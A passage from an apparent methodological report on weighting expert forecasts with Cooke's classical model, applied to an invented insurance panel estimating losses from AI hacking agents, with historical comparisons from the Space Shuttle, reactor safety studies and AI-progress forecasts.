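| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 |
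| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.0003 |

The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83. An expert whose ranges contain every answer gets only 0.55, because ranges that never miss are probably too wide. One more miss would have lowered A's score from 0.83 to 0.31.

The third row comes from an example in Hanea and Nane's *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021). Two experts give identical answers except for four medians, where one expert's values happen to equal the truth exactly. A median that equals the truth puts the question in the lower bin, so this expert scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that both are well calibrated and that the difference between such scores means little.

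*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) uses a coin example to defend counting how many true values fall in each bin instead of grading every answer separately. If an expert gives heads a 50 percent chance on each of 100 tosses, a rule that grades each toss and adds up the grades gives the same total for 100 heads as for 50. Counting shows that 100 heads is a poor match for the expert's 50 percent. The disadvantage is that the count ignores how far a true value falls outside an expert's range. If B's 95% value is 25, a true value of 26 lowers the accuracy score as much as a true value of 900.

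### From scores to weights

Accuracy alone would favour experts who give enormous ranges, so the classical model adds a score for information. For each question, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values that anyone gave, along with the true answer if it is known, and extends this interval by 10 percent at both ends. The information score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a flat one over the whole interval. If r is the share of the interval that each bin covers:

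information = Σ p ln(p / r)

A's and B's answers on the number of firms run from 0.5 to 40. Extending this interval and cutting it off at zero gives 0 to 43.95. B's two middle bins cover 23 percent of the extended interval but hold 90 percent of B's probability, so B's information score is 1.03, compared with 0.45 for A. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90 percent range, according to Cooke, though the shape of the distribution matters too. Hanea and Nane show that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the answers 15, 17 and 75 are about as informative as 40, 50 and 60, because almost half the probability in the first set lies between 15 and 17.

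An expert's weight is proportional to a product:

weight ∝ accuracy score × average information score, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off

Suppose that A's information score averages 1 over the calibration questions and B's averages 2. Multiplying these by their accuracy scores gives 0.83 and 0.0036, so A gets 99.6 percent of the weight. B's narrow ranges could not make up for the misses, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy scores often differ by many thousands. Information therefore matters only between experts of similar accuracy.

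The cut-off is there so that experts get their highest expected score in the long run by stating what they really believe. Cooke describes three ways to choose it. Analysts can include everyone, or exclude experts who score below a fixed level such as 0.05 or 0.01, in which case B gets no weight. They can also optimise the cut-off by scoring the combined distribution on the calibration questions at every possible cut-off, as if it came from an extra expert, and keeping the cut-off with the best score.

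Optimising typically gives weight to only one or two experts, so the estimates of ten or eleven people on the invented panel might have almost no effect on the final number. Their written reasons still go into the report, and their answers still help to set the interval for each question. But an organiser who has promised a bank the judgement of twelve specialists should probably explain this before the panel starts.

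### What the weights do to the forecast

To combine A and B, the classical model turns each expert's three values into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. It then takes the weighted average of the distributions.

| Firms with a large loss in 2027 (invented) | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 18 | 5 |
| 90 percent range | 1 to 37 | 0.5 to 40 |
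| Average | 16.8 | 13.5 |
| Expected annual loss per firm, at $25 million each | $420,000 | $338,000 |

Performance weighting cuts the median by more than two-thirds but the average by only a fifth. The loss model uses the average, so the insurer's premium changes much less than the median does. A's average is far above A's median because the model spreads 45 percent of A's probability evenly between 5 and 40. If the analyst spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale instead, the weighted average falls to about 11. Hanea and Nane suggest the logarithmic scale for answers that span more than four orders of magnitude, which these do not. Asking the experts for their 25% and 75% values as well would be better, because the result would then depend less on the analyst's choice of scale.

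The weighted range is also wider than the starting range of 0.4 to 10 that came from comparable events. The method gives nearly all the weight to an expert who claims to know little. That can be the right result, since an insurer is better off with a wide range that reflects the actual uncertainty than with a narrow range that is wrong, but it gives the insurer no reason to hold less capital.

### How well weighting has worked

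Many experts have B's problem, even when they answer questions from their own fields. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that only 133 of 516 experts in studies since 2006 reached an accuracy score of 0.05. Hanea and Nane report that 27 percent of 322 experts in earlier studies reached that score.

Combining the experts' estimates corrects most of this overconfidence, even without performance weights. Cooke's tables cover 58 studies from 2006 to 2021, and the equally weighted and performance-weighted combinations each scored below 0.05 in only three of them. When experts give narrow ranges that lie in different places, the mixture spans a wide range, so it is rarely overconfident. The main advantage of performance weights is that they can narrow the combined range without making it much less reliable.

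*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke multiplied the accuracy and information scores of each combined answer, and the performance-weighted answer scored higher in all but one study. The exception was a panel of four experts on child health insurance in Nebraska, where the performance-weighted answer had an accuracy score of 0.03 and the equally weighted one 0.37.

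That comparison overstates the benefit of performance weights because it uses the same questions to set and test them. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights on 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still outscored equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Their combined score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights in the original comparison, but only 1.4 times on the unused questions. Part of this drop is an artefact, because two leftover questions are too few to reliably distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

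The 2020 update by Cooke and colleagues covers 49 studies. In 42 of them, performance weights scored better overall than equal weights on questions that had not been used to set the weights. They were slightly less accurate, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but scored better overall because they were more informative. An insurer who worries more about being too confident than too vague might reasonably choose equal weights on the same evidence.

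The update also assessed point forecasts by measuring how far the median of each combined distribution was from the true value. The usual shortcut of averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted distribution and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted one. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error by only about 12 percent compared with equal weighting, and this was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

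Most of the studies concern nature, medicine or engineering. Three in Cooke's tables are closer to AI agents because they involve people who choose what to do.

| Subject | Experts | Questions | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, performance weights | Accuracy × information, equal | Accuracy × information, performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 7 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
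| Geopolitics | 8 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Political violence | 16 | 21 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Performance weights helped in the first two studies and hurt in the last, which had the most experts and questions. All three comparisons use the same questions that set the weights, which should have favoured weighting. Three studies can't show that weighting works worse when human opponents are involved, but they give little reason to assume it works just as well.

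### Objections and replies

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the weights would also work on new questions. In 2008 he removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40.

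Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32 percent. The analyst then tests that forecast on the removed tail. This bias is real and justifies testing on larger groups of questions. But the example also shows that a single answer can shift the weights from equal to four to one, even when the two experts have done equally well.

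Instability is a serious problem in real panels too. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Choosing 13 of the questions to set the weights gives 560 possible sets. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these sets, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 (no influence) to 1 (complete control). Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general, but not the particular weights in any one study.

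Ten questions are also very few for this kind of test. A common rule of thumb is to expect at least five results in each bin, which would take 100 questions. A relaxed version that expects one would still take 20. By direct calculation, an expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time would score at least 0.05 in about 70 percent of ten-question tests. A perfectly calibrated expert would score below 0.05 in about 3 percent of them, so that cutoff would exclude at least one expert from almost a third of panels of twelve such experts.

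Cooke agrees that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but answers that panels usually contain such differences. In the 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically almost a million times the worst expert's. This is a good argument for excluding B, but it does little to justify the weights of the remaining experts. The formula gives someone who scored 0.83 twice the weight of an equally informative colleague who scored 0.39, and Hanea and Nane say not to take that difference seriously.

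Bolger and Rowe raised a broader objection in two 2015 papers, arguing in the title of the second that only experimental evidence will determine whether unequal weights are useful. Hanea and Nane respond that, as far as they know, critics have not named any principle of rational agreement that the method violates. This doesn't really answer the call for experiments. The existing data come from commissioned studies in which the organisers chose the questions, and Cooke is an author of most of the analyses. Colson and Cooke note that some outside analysts' programs did not reproduce the results of Cooke's software, which makes the disagreements harder to interpret.

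Performance weights aren't guaranteed to improve any single study either. On a panel about surgical procedures in San Diego, they looked better than equal weights on the full set of questions but did worse on questions that weren't used to set the weights, whatever the size of the split. When 80 percent of the questions were used to set the weights, their combined score was less than half that of equal weights. On a panel about biological agents, where performance weights had also looked good on the full set, their score at the same split was twice that of equal weights. Colson and Cooke suggest that organisers might use equal weights for a study if performance weights fail this test. This seems sensible for the invented panel, and the organisers should announce the rule before they see any answers.

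### Earlier panels in cyber security

Security researchers tried the method well before AI agents existed. Ryan, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2012), including Cooke, developed a questionnaire for *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation*. Two security specialists and two specialists in expert judgement wrote it and tested it on a small group. The researchers then asked experts calibration and target questions in structured interviews, and turned the answers into prior distributions for a model of cyberattacks, the kind of prior an analyst needs when there are no recorded incidents.

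*Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) used the classical model to estimate how often attackers manage to run their own code on someone else's machine through a software flaw in 24 scenarios. The expected success rate ranged from 15 to 67 percent for attacks on servers and from 43 to 67 percent for attacks on users' programs, depending on the protections in place.

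Researchers usually can't check such estimates against outcomes, but a related study, *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, did. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues surveyed 15 experts who took part in a cyber defence exercise and compared their estimates with the attacks that other participants carried out. The experts were generally fairly inaccurate. Weighting them by expertise would probably have produced a better model, though one exercise with 15 experts is weak evidence.

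Seniority appears to be a poor substitute for calibration questions when weighting experts. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested three possible substitutes in four cyber security surveys with 271 participants. Neither experience nor people's own rating of their knowledge correlated significantly with calibration. Agreement with the other experts correlated significantly, at about 0.41 on average, which accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in calibration.

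Weighting experts by their agreement with each other, instead of by measured performance, would be risky on a panel about AI agents. The person who disagrees may be the only one who has seen what an unreleased model can do. If everyone has the same outdated picture of attackers, weighting by agreement will give the most influence to the experts whose views are closest to that picture.

### Whether the skill carries over

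The classical model assumes that experts who do well on calibration questions will also do well on the target question. None of the large comparisons tests this directly. Colson and Cooke, for example, set weights on eight calibration questions and test them on two more from the same set. In most studies, the organisers never learn the answer to the target question. The difference between calibration and target questions is unusually large for AI agents, because organisers can write calibration questions about last year's attacks by people, but the target question is about attacks that agents will carry out next year.

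Some of what the questions measure probably does carry over to AI. B's six misses were evenly split between too high and too low, so B's problem was a habit of giving narrow ranges rather than a wrong theory about hackers. There is little reason to expect B to drop that habit on questions about AI, where B has even less evidence.

Cooke and colleagues provide some evidence that such differences between experts are more than luck. For each of the 49 panels, they shuffled the answers to each question among the members 1,000 times, creating artificial experts with random mixtures of the real experts' answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, their average accuracy score should exceed that of 95 percent of the shuffled versions in two or three panels. It did so in 20. By their estimate, luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

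However, the shuffling test cannot distinguish lasting differences between experts from temporary ones. An expert who was tired or distracted throughout the calibration session would differ consistently from the others, but might do fine on the target question a week later. The test also cannot distinguish a general habit, such as giving narrow ranges, from knowledge of the particular subject the questions covered.

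Knowledge is less likely to carry over. Someone who knows how long banks take to install security updates may know little about how quickly criminals will adopt agents. Hanea and Nane write that we don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields. They see no reason to expect good performance on one kind of task to transfer to another, and cite two studies in which people who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

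Experts' performance is hardest to measure when they estimate uplift, the advantage that attackers gain from AI. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* explains that SaferAI's experts estimate uplift from benchmark results. Organisers can test how well experts predict benchmark results and ordinary cybercrime, but they can't yet test how well experts infer the effect on cybercrime from benchmark results, which is what the experts are there to do.

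Weighting also doesn't help much if the whole panel is wrong in the same direction. The worst result in Cooke's tables comes from five experts forecasting antimicrobial resistance in Spain. Equal weights gave an accuracy score of about 0.00001, and performance weights raised it to 0.00004. If all twelve members of the invented panel badly underestimate agents, giving A more weight than B will make very little difference.

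The calibration questions are good evidence that B's range of 15 to 25 is too narrow, but much weaker evidence that A's 5 is closer to the truth than B's 20. The weights discard both B's range and B's median. The organisers could reduce this problem by showing experts their results before they answer the target question. B, having learned that six of ten ranges missed, might widen the range to 3 to 60 and keep the median at 20. But B's score would then reflect habits that B may have given up. The organisers could score the experts again with a second, shorter set of calibration questions after the feedback, if the experts are willing to answer more questions.

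The organisers could also partly test whether weights earned on one kind of question carry over to another. They would set the weights using only questions about human attackers and defenders, then check whether those weights beat equal weights on questions about what AI models can do. Failing this test would be a good reason not to use the weights for the target question, though passing would not prove that they suit it. One panel has too few questions for a clear result, so several organisers would have to pool their data.

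### Choosing calibration questions

Hanea and Nane prefer calibration questions from the target's own field to those from a neighbouring field, and questions about the future to questions about the past. The ideal is a forecast in the same field that resolves soon after the panel meets. Most real studies have to settle for either a neighbouring field or questions about the past. Four kinds of question seem feasible for the invented panel, and each could mislead in a different way.

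| Kind of question | Invented example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation results | In how many of 50 simulated company networks will a new AI model reach the main server, in tests due out next month? | Simulated networks may have no defenders who react, and insiders may already know the result |
| Exploitation counts | How many of the software flaws disclosed this month will attackers have used by the end of next month? | The count depends on who is looking, and mostly reflects human attackers |
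| Patch times | How many days will it take for half of a country's banks to install a given update? | It covers defence only, and may reward people who know one product |
| Claims data | How many of an insurer's 2,000 financial clients claimed over $1 million for an intrusion last year? | Old claims describe attackers without agents, and some losses arrive late or never become claims |

Evaluation results are closest to the new part of the problem, but they favour the panel's model evaluators, who know which tests are easy. Claims data are closest to the loss the insurer cares about, but they favour the claims specialists and don't show how agents affect losses. Using all four kinds prevents one profession from dominating, and Hanea and Nane recommend this balance when a study covers several disciplines. Tournament records could add evidence about the two superforecasters, but the other ten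 members have none.

How the answer to a test question was measured can matter more than the question's topic. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) made 1,223 attempts to break into machines with ready-made attack scripts that they did not adjust. Eight attempts succeeded (0.7 percent), all using the same script. Suppose an organiser asks experts what share of the attempts succeeded. An expert who imagines a skilled attacker adapting each script might reasonably answer 20 to 60 percent, in line with the estimates for servers from Sommestad and colleagues' earlier panel. The expert's low score would then reflect a misunderstanding of how the attacks were carried out rather than poor judgement.

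Calibration questions based on public data have similar problems. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (Mell, Bojanova and Cardoso Galhardo, 2024) used public feeds to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a given type of software weakness in any 30-day window. It examined 130 common types from April 2021 to March 2024 and found that attackers did not constantly exploit 92 percent of them. A facilitator could write a dozen calibration questions from these data in an afternoon. But the questions need to define "constantly" and name the feed, and an expert with a web browser can find the published answers in minutes. For questions about the past, Hanea and Nane therefore want the facilitator to be present while the expert answers, if only by video call.

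The accuracy score also assumes that the questions are independent, which is hard to arrange for questions about AI. Suppose five of the ten questions concern tests of the same new model, and the model turns out to be much better than everyone expected. An expert who underestimated it could miss all five on the same side and get counts of (0, 1, 4, 5) and a score of 0.0003. The formula counts five separate errors, although they all came from one misjudgement about the model. Organisers should take at most one or two questions from any single model, software flaw or company.

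The questions should have the same form as the target. If the target is a number of firms, most calibration questions should also ask for counts, and they should require experts to weigh several uncertainties instead of recalling a fact. Small counts cause trouble because the classical model treats every quantity as continuous. If an expert expects one loss, the only whole number they can give as a 5% value is zero. That implies a 5% chance of no losses, and most such experts believe the chance is much higher. Calibration questions with answers in the dozens or hundreds avoid this problem. For the target question, the organisers should explain that experts can give answers such as 0.5.

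Cooke's usual minimum is eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more. The invented panel would do better with 20, which is enough for one expected result in each of the model's outer bins. Adding the six target questions makes 26. Hemming and colleagues suggest a limit of 15 to 20 for one day, so the panel would need a second session. At least two specialists outside the panel should test the questions first, since anyone who helps write them can't answer them fairly.

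For a 2027 premium, the organisers could ask the experts ten questions about the past, answered under supervision, and ten about results due within six weeks. They would fix a cut-off of 0.05 before anyone answers, and calculate the forecast with both equal and performance weights. If the two averages are as close as 16.8 and 13.5, the insurer can use either without much effect on the premium. If they differ by a factor of five, the organisers should find out which experts cause the difference and read their reasons before deciding how far to trust weights based on 20 questions about other topics.

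## How well experts and forecasters have predicted unprecedented events

Some past estimates of the probability of unprecedented events are now old enough to compare with what happened. These comparisons provide evidence of how well experts estimate such events, which calibration questions can't provide. The clearest cases come from engineering, where people estimated the chance of a disaster before the first one occurred. Forecasts about AI have a shorter record but are closer to the panel's subject.

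### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the chance of losing a NASA Space Shuttle on any one flight differed by a factor of 1,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger disaster of January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

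The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. The table compares this record with two estimates reported by Feynman and two risk analyses cited in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The comparison assumes that the risk was the same on every flight.

| Estimated risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of exactly two |
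|---|---|---|
| Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| Wiggins analysis, low end, 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Wiggins analysis, high end, 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 24% |
| Weatherwax analysis, 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 16% |

Two losses are enough to reject the managers' figure but too few to choose between the last two rows. The engineers also disagreed about the chance of a main engine failure. Those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The engines caused neither loss, so the consultant was probably too pessimistic.

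A simple base rate would have given NASA a better estimate than its managers did. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring this to just under 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two such rockets, so the risk per flight would be about 1 in 50. NASA officials had rejected the comparison, arguing that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A booster destroyed one Shuttle in 135 flights, so the estimate of 1 in 50 was too high by a factor of less than three, while the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 1,500.

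Officials also misread their near misses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, in one case through a third of the radius. In tests, a seal failed only when it was cut through a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that surviving one round of Russian roulette is "little comfort for the next". A bank could make the same mistake if it stopped an AI agent one step before the agent reached the payment system and recorded the event as proof that its defences work.

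The engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage. It put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12 and found little improvement over the first 25 flights. At 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is only 12 percent, so NASA seems to have been lucky before Challenger. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, said in an interview reposted by collectSPACE that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair for the 1 in 12 figure, which depends on knowing what caused both accidents, but it does not excuse the estimate of 1 in 100,000.

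Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed analysis just before the Challenger flight would have put the risk at only a fifth of its true level, because it would have omitted or underestimated the causes of both shuttle accidents. The true risk was about 10 times the estimate for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and 3 times the estimate for the American Atlas. The estimate was nearly right for Delta, which reused a design whose early faults engineers had already fixed. Cross and Vesely similarly explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk models usually describe mature rockets, while new ones fail more often.

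AI agents are a new technology, so an estimate built from listed attack steps probably omits something too. Multiplying the invented figure of four losses a year by 3 to 10 gives 12 to 40. At 40, agents would cause as many large losses as all human intruders do, which seems too high for 2027. The factors also come largely from programmes with a history of accidents, where underestimates are most likely. The factors are a reason to widen the upper end of a range, but not to multiply every estimate by five.

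### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers made a more careful attempt in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first modern, detailed analysis of what might go wrong in a reactor. WASH-1400 estimated the chance of an accident that melts the core at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

A review group led by Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, later praised the method but found that the error ranges were far too narrow. The group could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. In a policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable. But it supported wider use of the method, and its staff could still compare designs or accident sequences as long as they took the criticisms into account.

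Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The President's Commission found that a valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and that poorly trained operators had then made "what should have been a minor incident" much worse. Nuclear engineers often credit WASH-1400 with identifying small leaks and human error as a greater danger than the burst of a large pipe. But Benjamin and colleagues note that the study left poor control-room instruments out of its calculation, and at Three Mile Island the light for the valve showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

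The study's overall estimate of the core-melt rate was more accurate than its critics might have expected. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so the estimate implied a 2 percent chance of a core melt at any of them by then. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the study's estimate for that kind of radioactive release. By 2014 the world had seen three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. If the predicted rate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4 percent.

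That comparison is rough because the study covered American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. It also counts Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in the 1970s was 4 to 10 times the estimate. A range as wide as Lewis's group wanted might well have included that risk. An insurer should probably not expect greater accuracy from a panel on AI agents, since agents, unlike reactors, can search for new ways to fail.

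### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled so far. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

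| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four surprises are closer to one mistake about language models than to four separate mistakes. The participants were too optimistic about another technology, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes captured and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

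Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, but the superforecasters' general skill did not prevent them from being much further off on AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

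| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
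| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table suggests. But the timing of his comparison makes forecasters seem somewhat more prone to underestimate than they were. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, while one that looked too high might still come true. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by December may prove too high.

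Forecasters appear to have done better in a survey with a full year of results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts from 421 people with the scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40 percent, against a result of 40.7) and for a test of machine-learning research. It was too high for one programming test and too low for a test of computer use. The forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were forecasting only about a year ahead.

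The direction of forecasters' errors can also change. Open Philanthropy (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. Since then, they have expected too little and been slow to correct for it. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, that year.

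### Two dates that arrived early

When a risk panel's estimate of harm depends on AI capabilities, it matters if the panel predicts those capabilities too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, most participants said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

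The panel had also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert gave 0.3 percent as a baseline, but 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. A government that kept using 0.3 percent after April 2025 would, by the experts' own reasoning, have understated the risk fivefold. Because the organisers had asked for both numbers, it could switch to 1.5 percent without reconvening the panel.

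The switch is not automatic, though, because an expert who sees a model pass a test five years early might conclude either that the world is more dangerous or that the test was easier than it looked. The organisers should ask experts which conclusion they draw.

The worm study by Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, has a less clear-cut result. In the summer of 2025, their panel also estimated when the study's condition would be met, meaning that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could write elite exploits. The summary gives median estimates of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, while the detailed section on the forecasts gives 2032 and 2030.

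In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. On the same flaws, Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits. Halstead and Righetti now call the panel's dates conservative, but they don't think AI has met the condition. None of the exploits Anthropic has described meets all four of their criteria for an elite exploit. The closest gives complete control of a server without any action by the victim, but it works only on FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on too few machines to qualify. The condition also concerns hackers of moderate skill, whereas Anthropic's specialists produced these results with a great deal of computing power.

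### Forecasts about cyber security

Epoch AI's survey asked respondents to forecast the top score on Cybench, a hacking test of 40 tasks from professional competitions. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62 percent, but the best model reached 82 percent. This was the largest error on any of the survey's five tests. Some respondents thought companies would withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny.

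Part of the error came from the organisers. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that they told respondents the best score was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 percentage points. Adding that gain to 45 percent gives a forecast of 72 percent, which would have halved the error.

The same people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models are. They gave 60 percent for cyber security, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Forecasts like these can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26,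 about the same as the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are only weak evidence of how well these people forecast.

This evidence concerns what models can do, not how often attackers succeed with them. In Holm, Sommestad and colleagues' cyber defence exercise, the 15 experts' estimates about attacks were fairly inaccurate, but the attackers were people. An insurer can't derive a correction factor for the hypothetical panel from a hacking test and one exercise.

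### From capability to harm

People who underestimate AI's progress do not necessarily underestimate its danger, because they may overestimate how much harm a given capability causes. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Halstead and Righetti's panel apparently underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance, yet its estimates of worm damage without further progress in AI were about ten times what history implies. Epoch AI's respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. But they expected leading AI companies to earn about half of what they did. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

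The invented example shows how the two errors can offset each other. The expert gave a one-in-three chance that a capable hacking agent would become free to download, and expected eight losses a year if it did and two if it didn't, which averages to four. Suppose the agent is released, but banks defend themselves better than the expert imagined and the true rate is three losses a year. The expert expected AI to progress too slowly, but the forecast of four losses was still too high.

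An organiser who thinks the panel underestimates how soon the capability will arrive should therefore correct the probability of the capability rather than the final average. Raising that probability from one in three to two in three increases the average from four losses to six. Doubling the average itself would give eight, which would be correct only if the agent were certain to appear.

### From common events to rare ones

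Good forecasts of common events are little evidence of good forecasts of rare ones. Suppose an expert gives each of 38 independent events a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the true chance is 1 in 100. There is a 68 percent probability that none of them happens, and the expert would then look accurate. By the rule of three, we would need about 300 such forecasts with no event to rule out a true chance of 1 in 100, and about 1,000 to rule out 1 in 333.

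The usual scores can also hide enormous errors. Before Challenger, NASA's managers had a better Brier score than its engineers because they had given a lower probability to an accident, and none had happened yet. Even after all 135 flights, the sum of the squared errors is 2.00 for the managers and 1.97 for the engineers, though the engineers' estimate was a thousand times higher. A logarithmic score separates them much better. It adds −ln(p) for each flight, where p is the probability given to what happened, and totals 23.0 for the managers and 10.5 for the engineers. But the gap comes almost entirely from the two accidents. Without them, the managers would have had the better logarithmic score as well.

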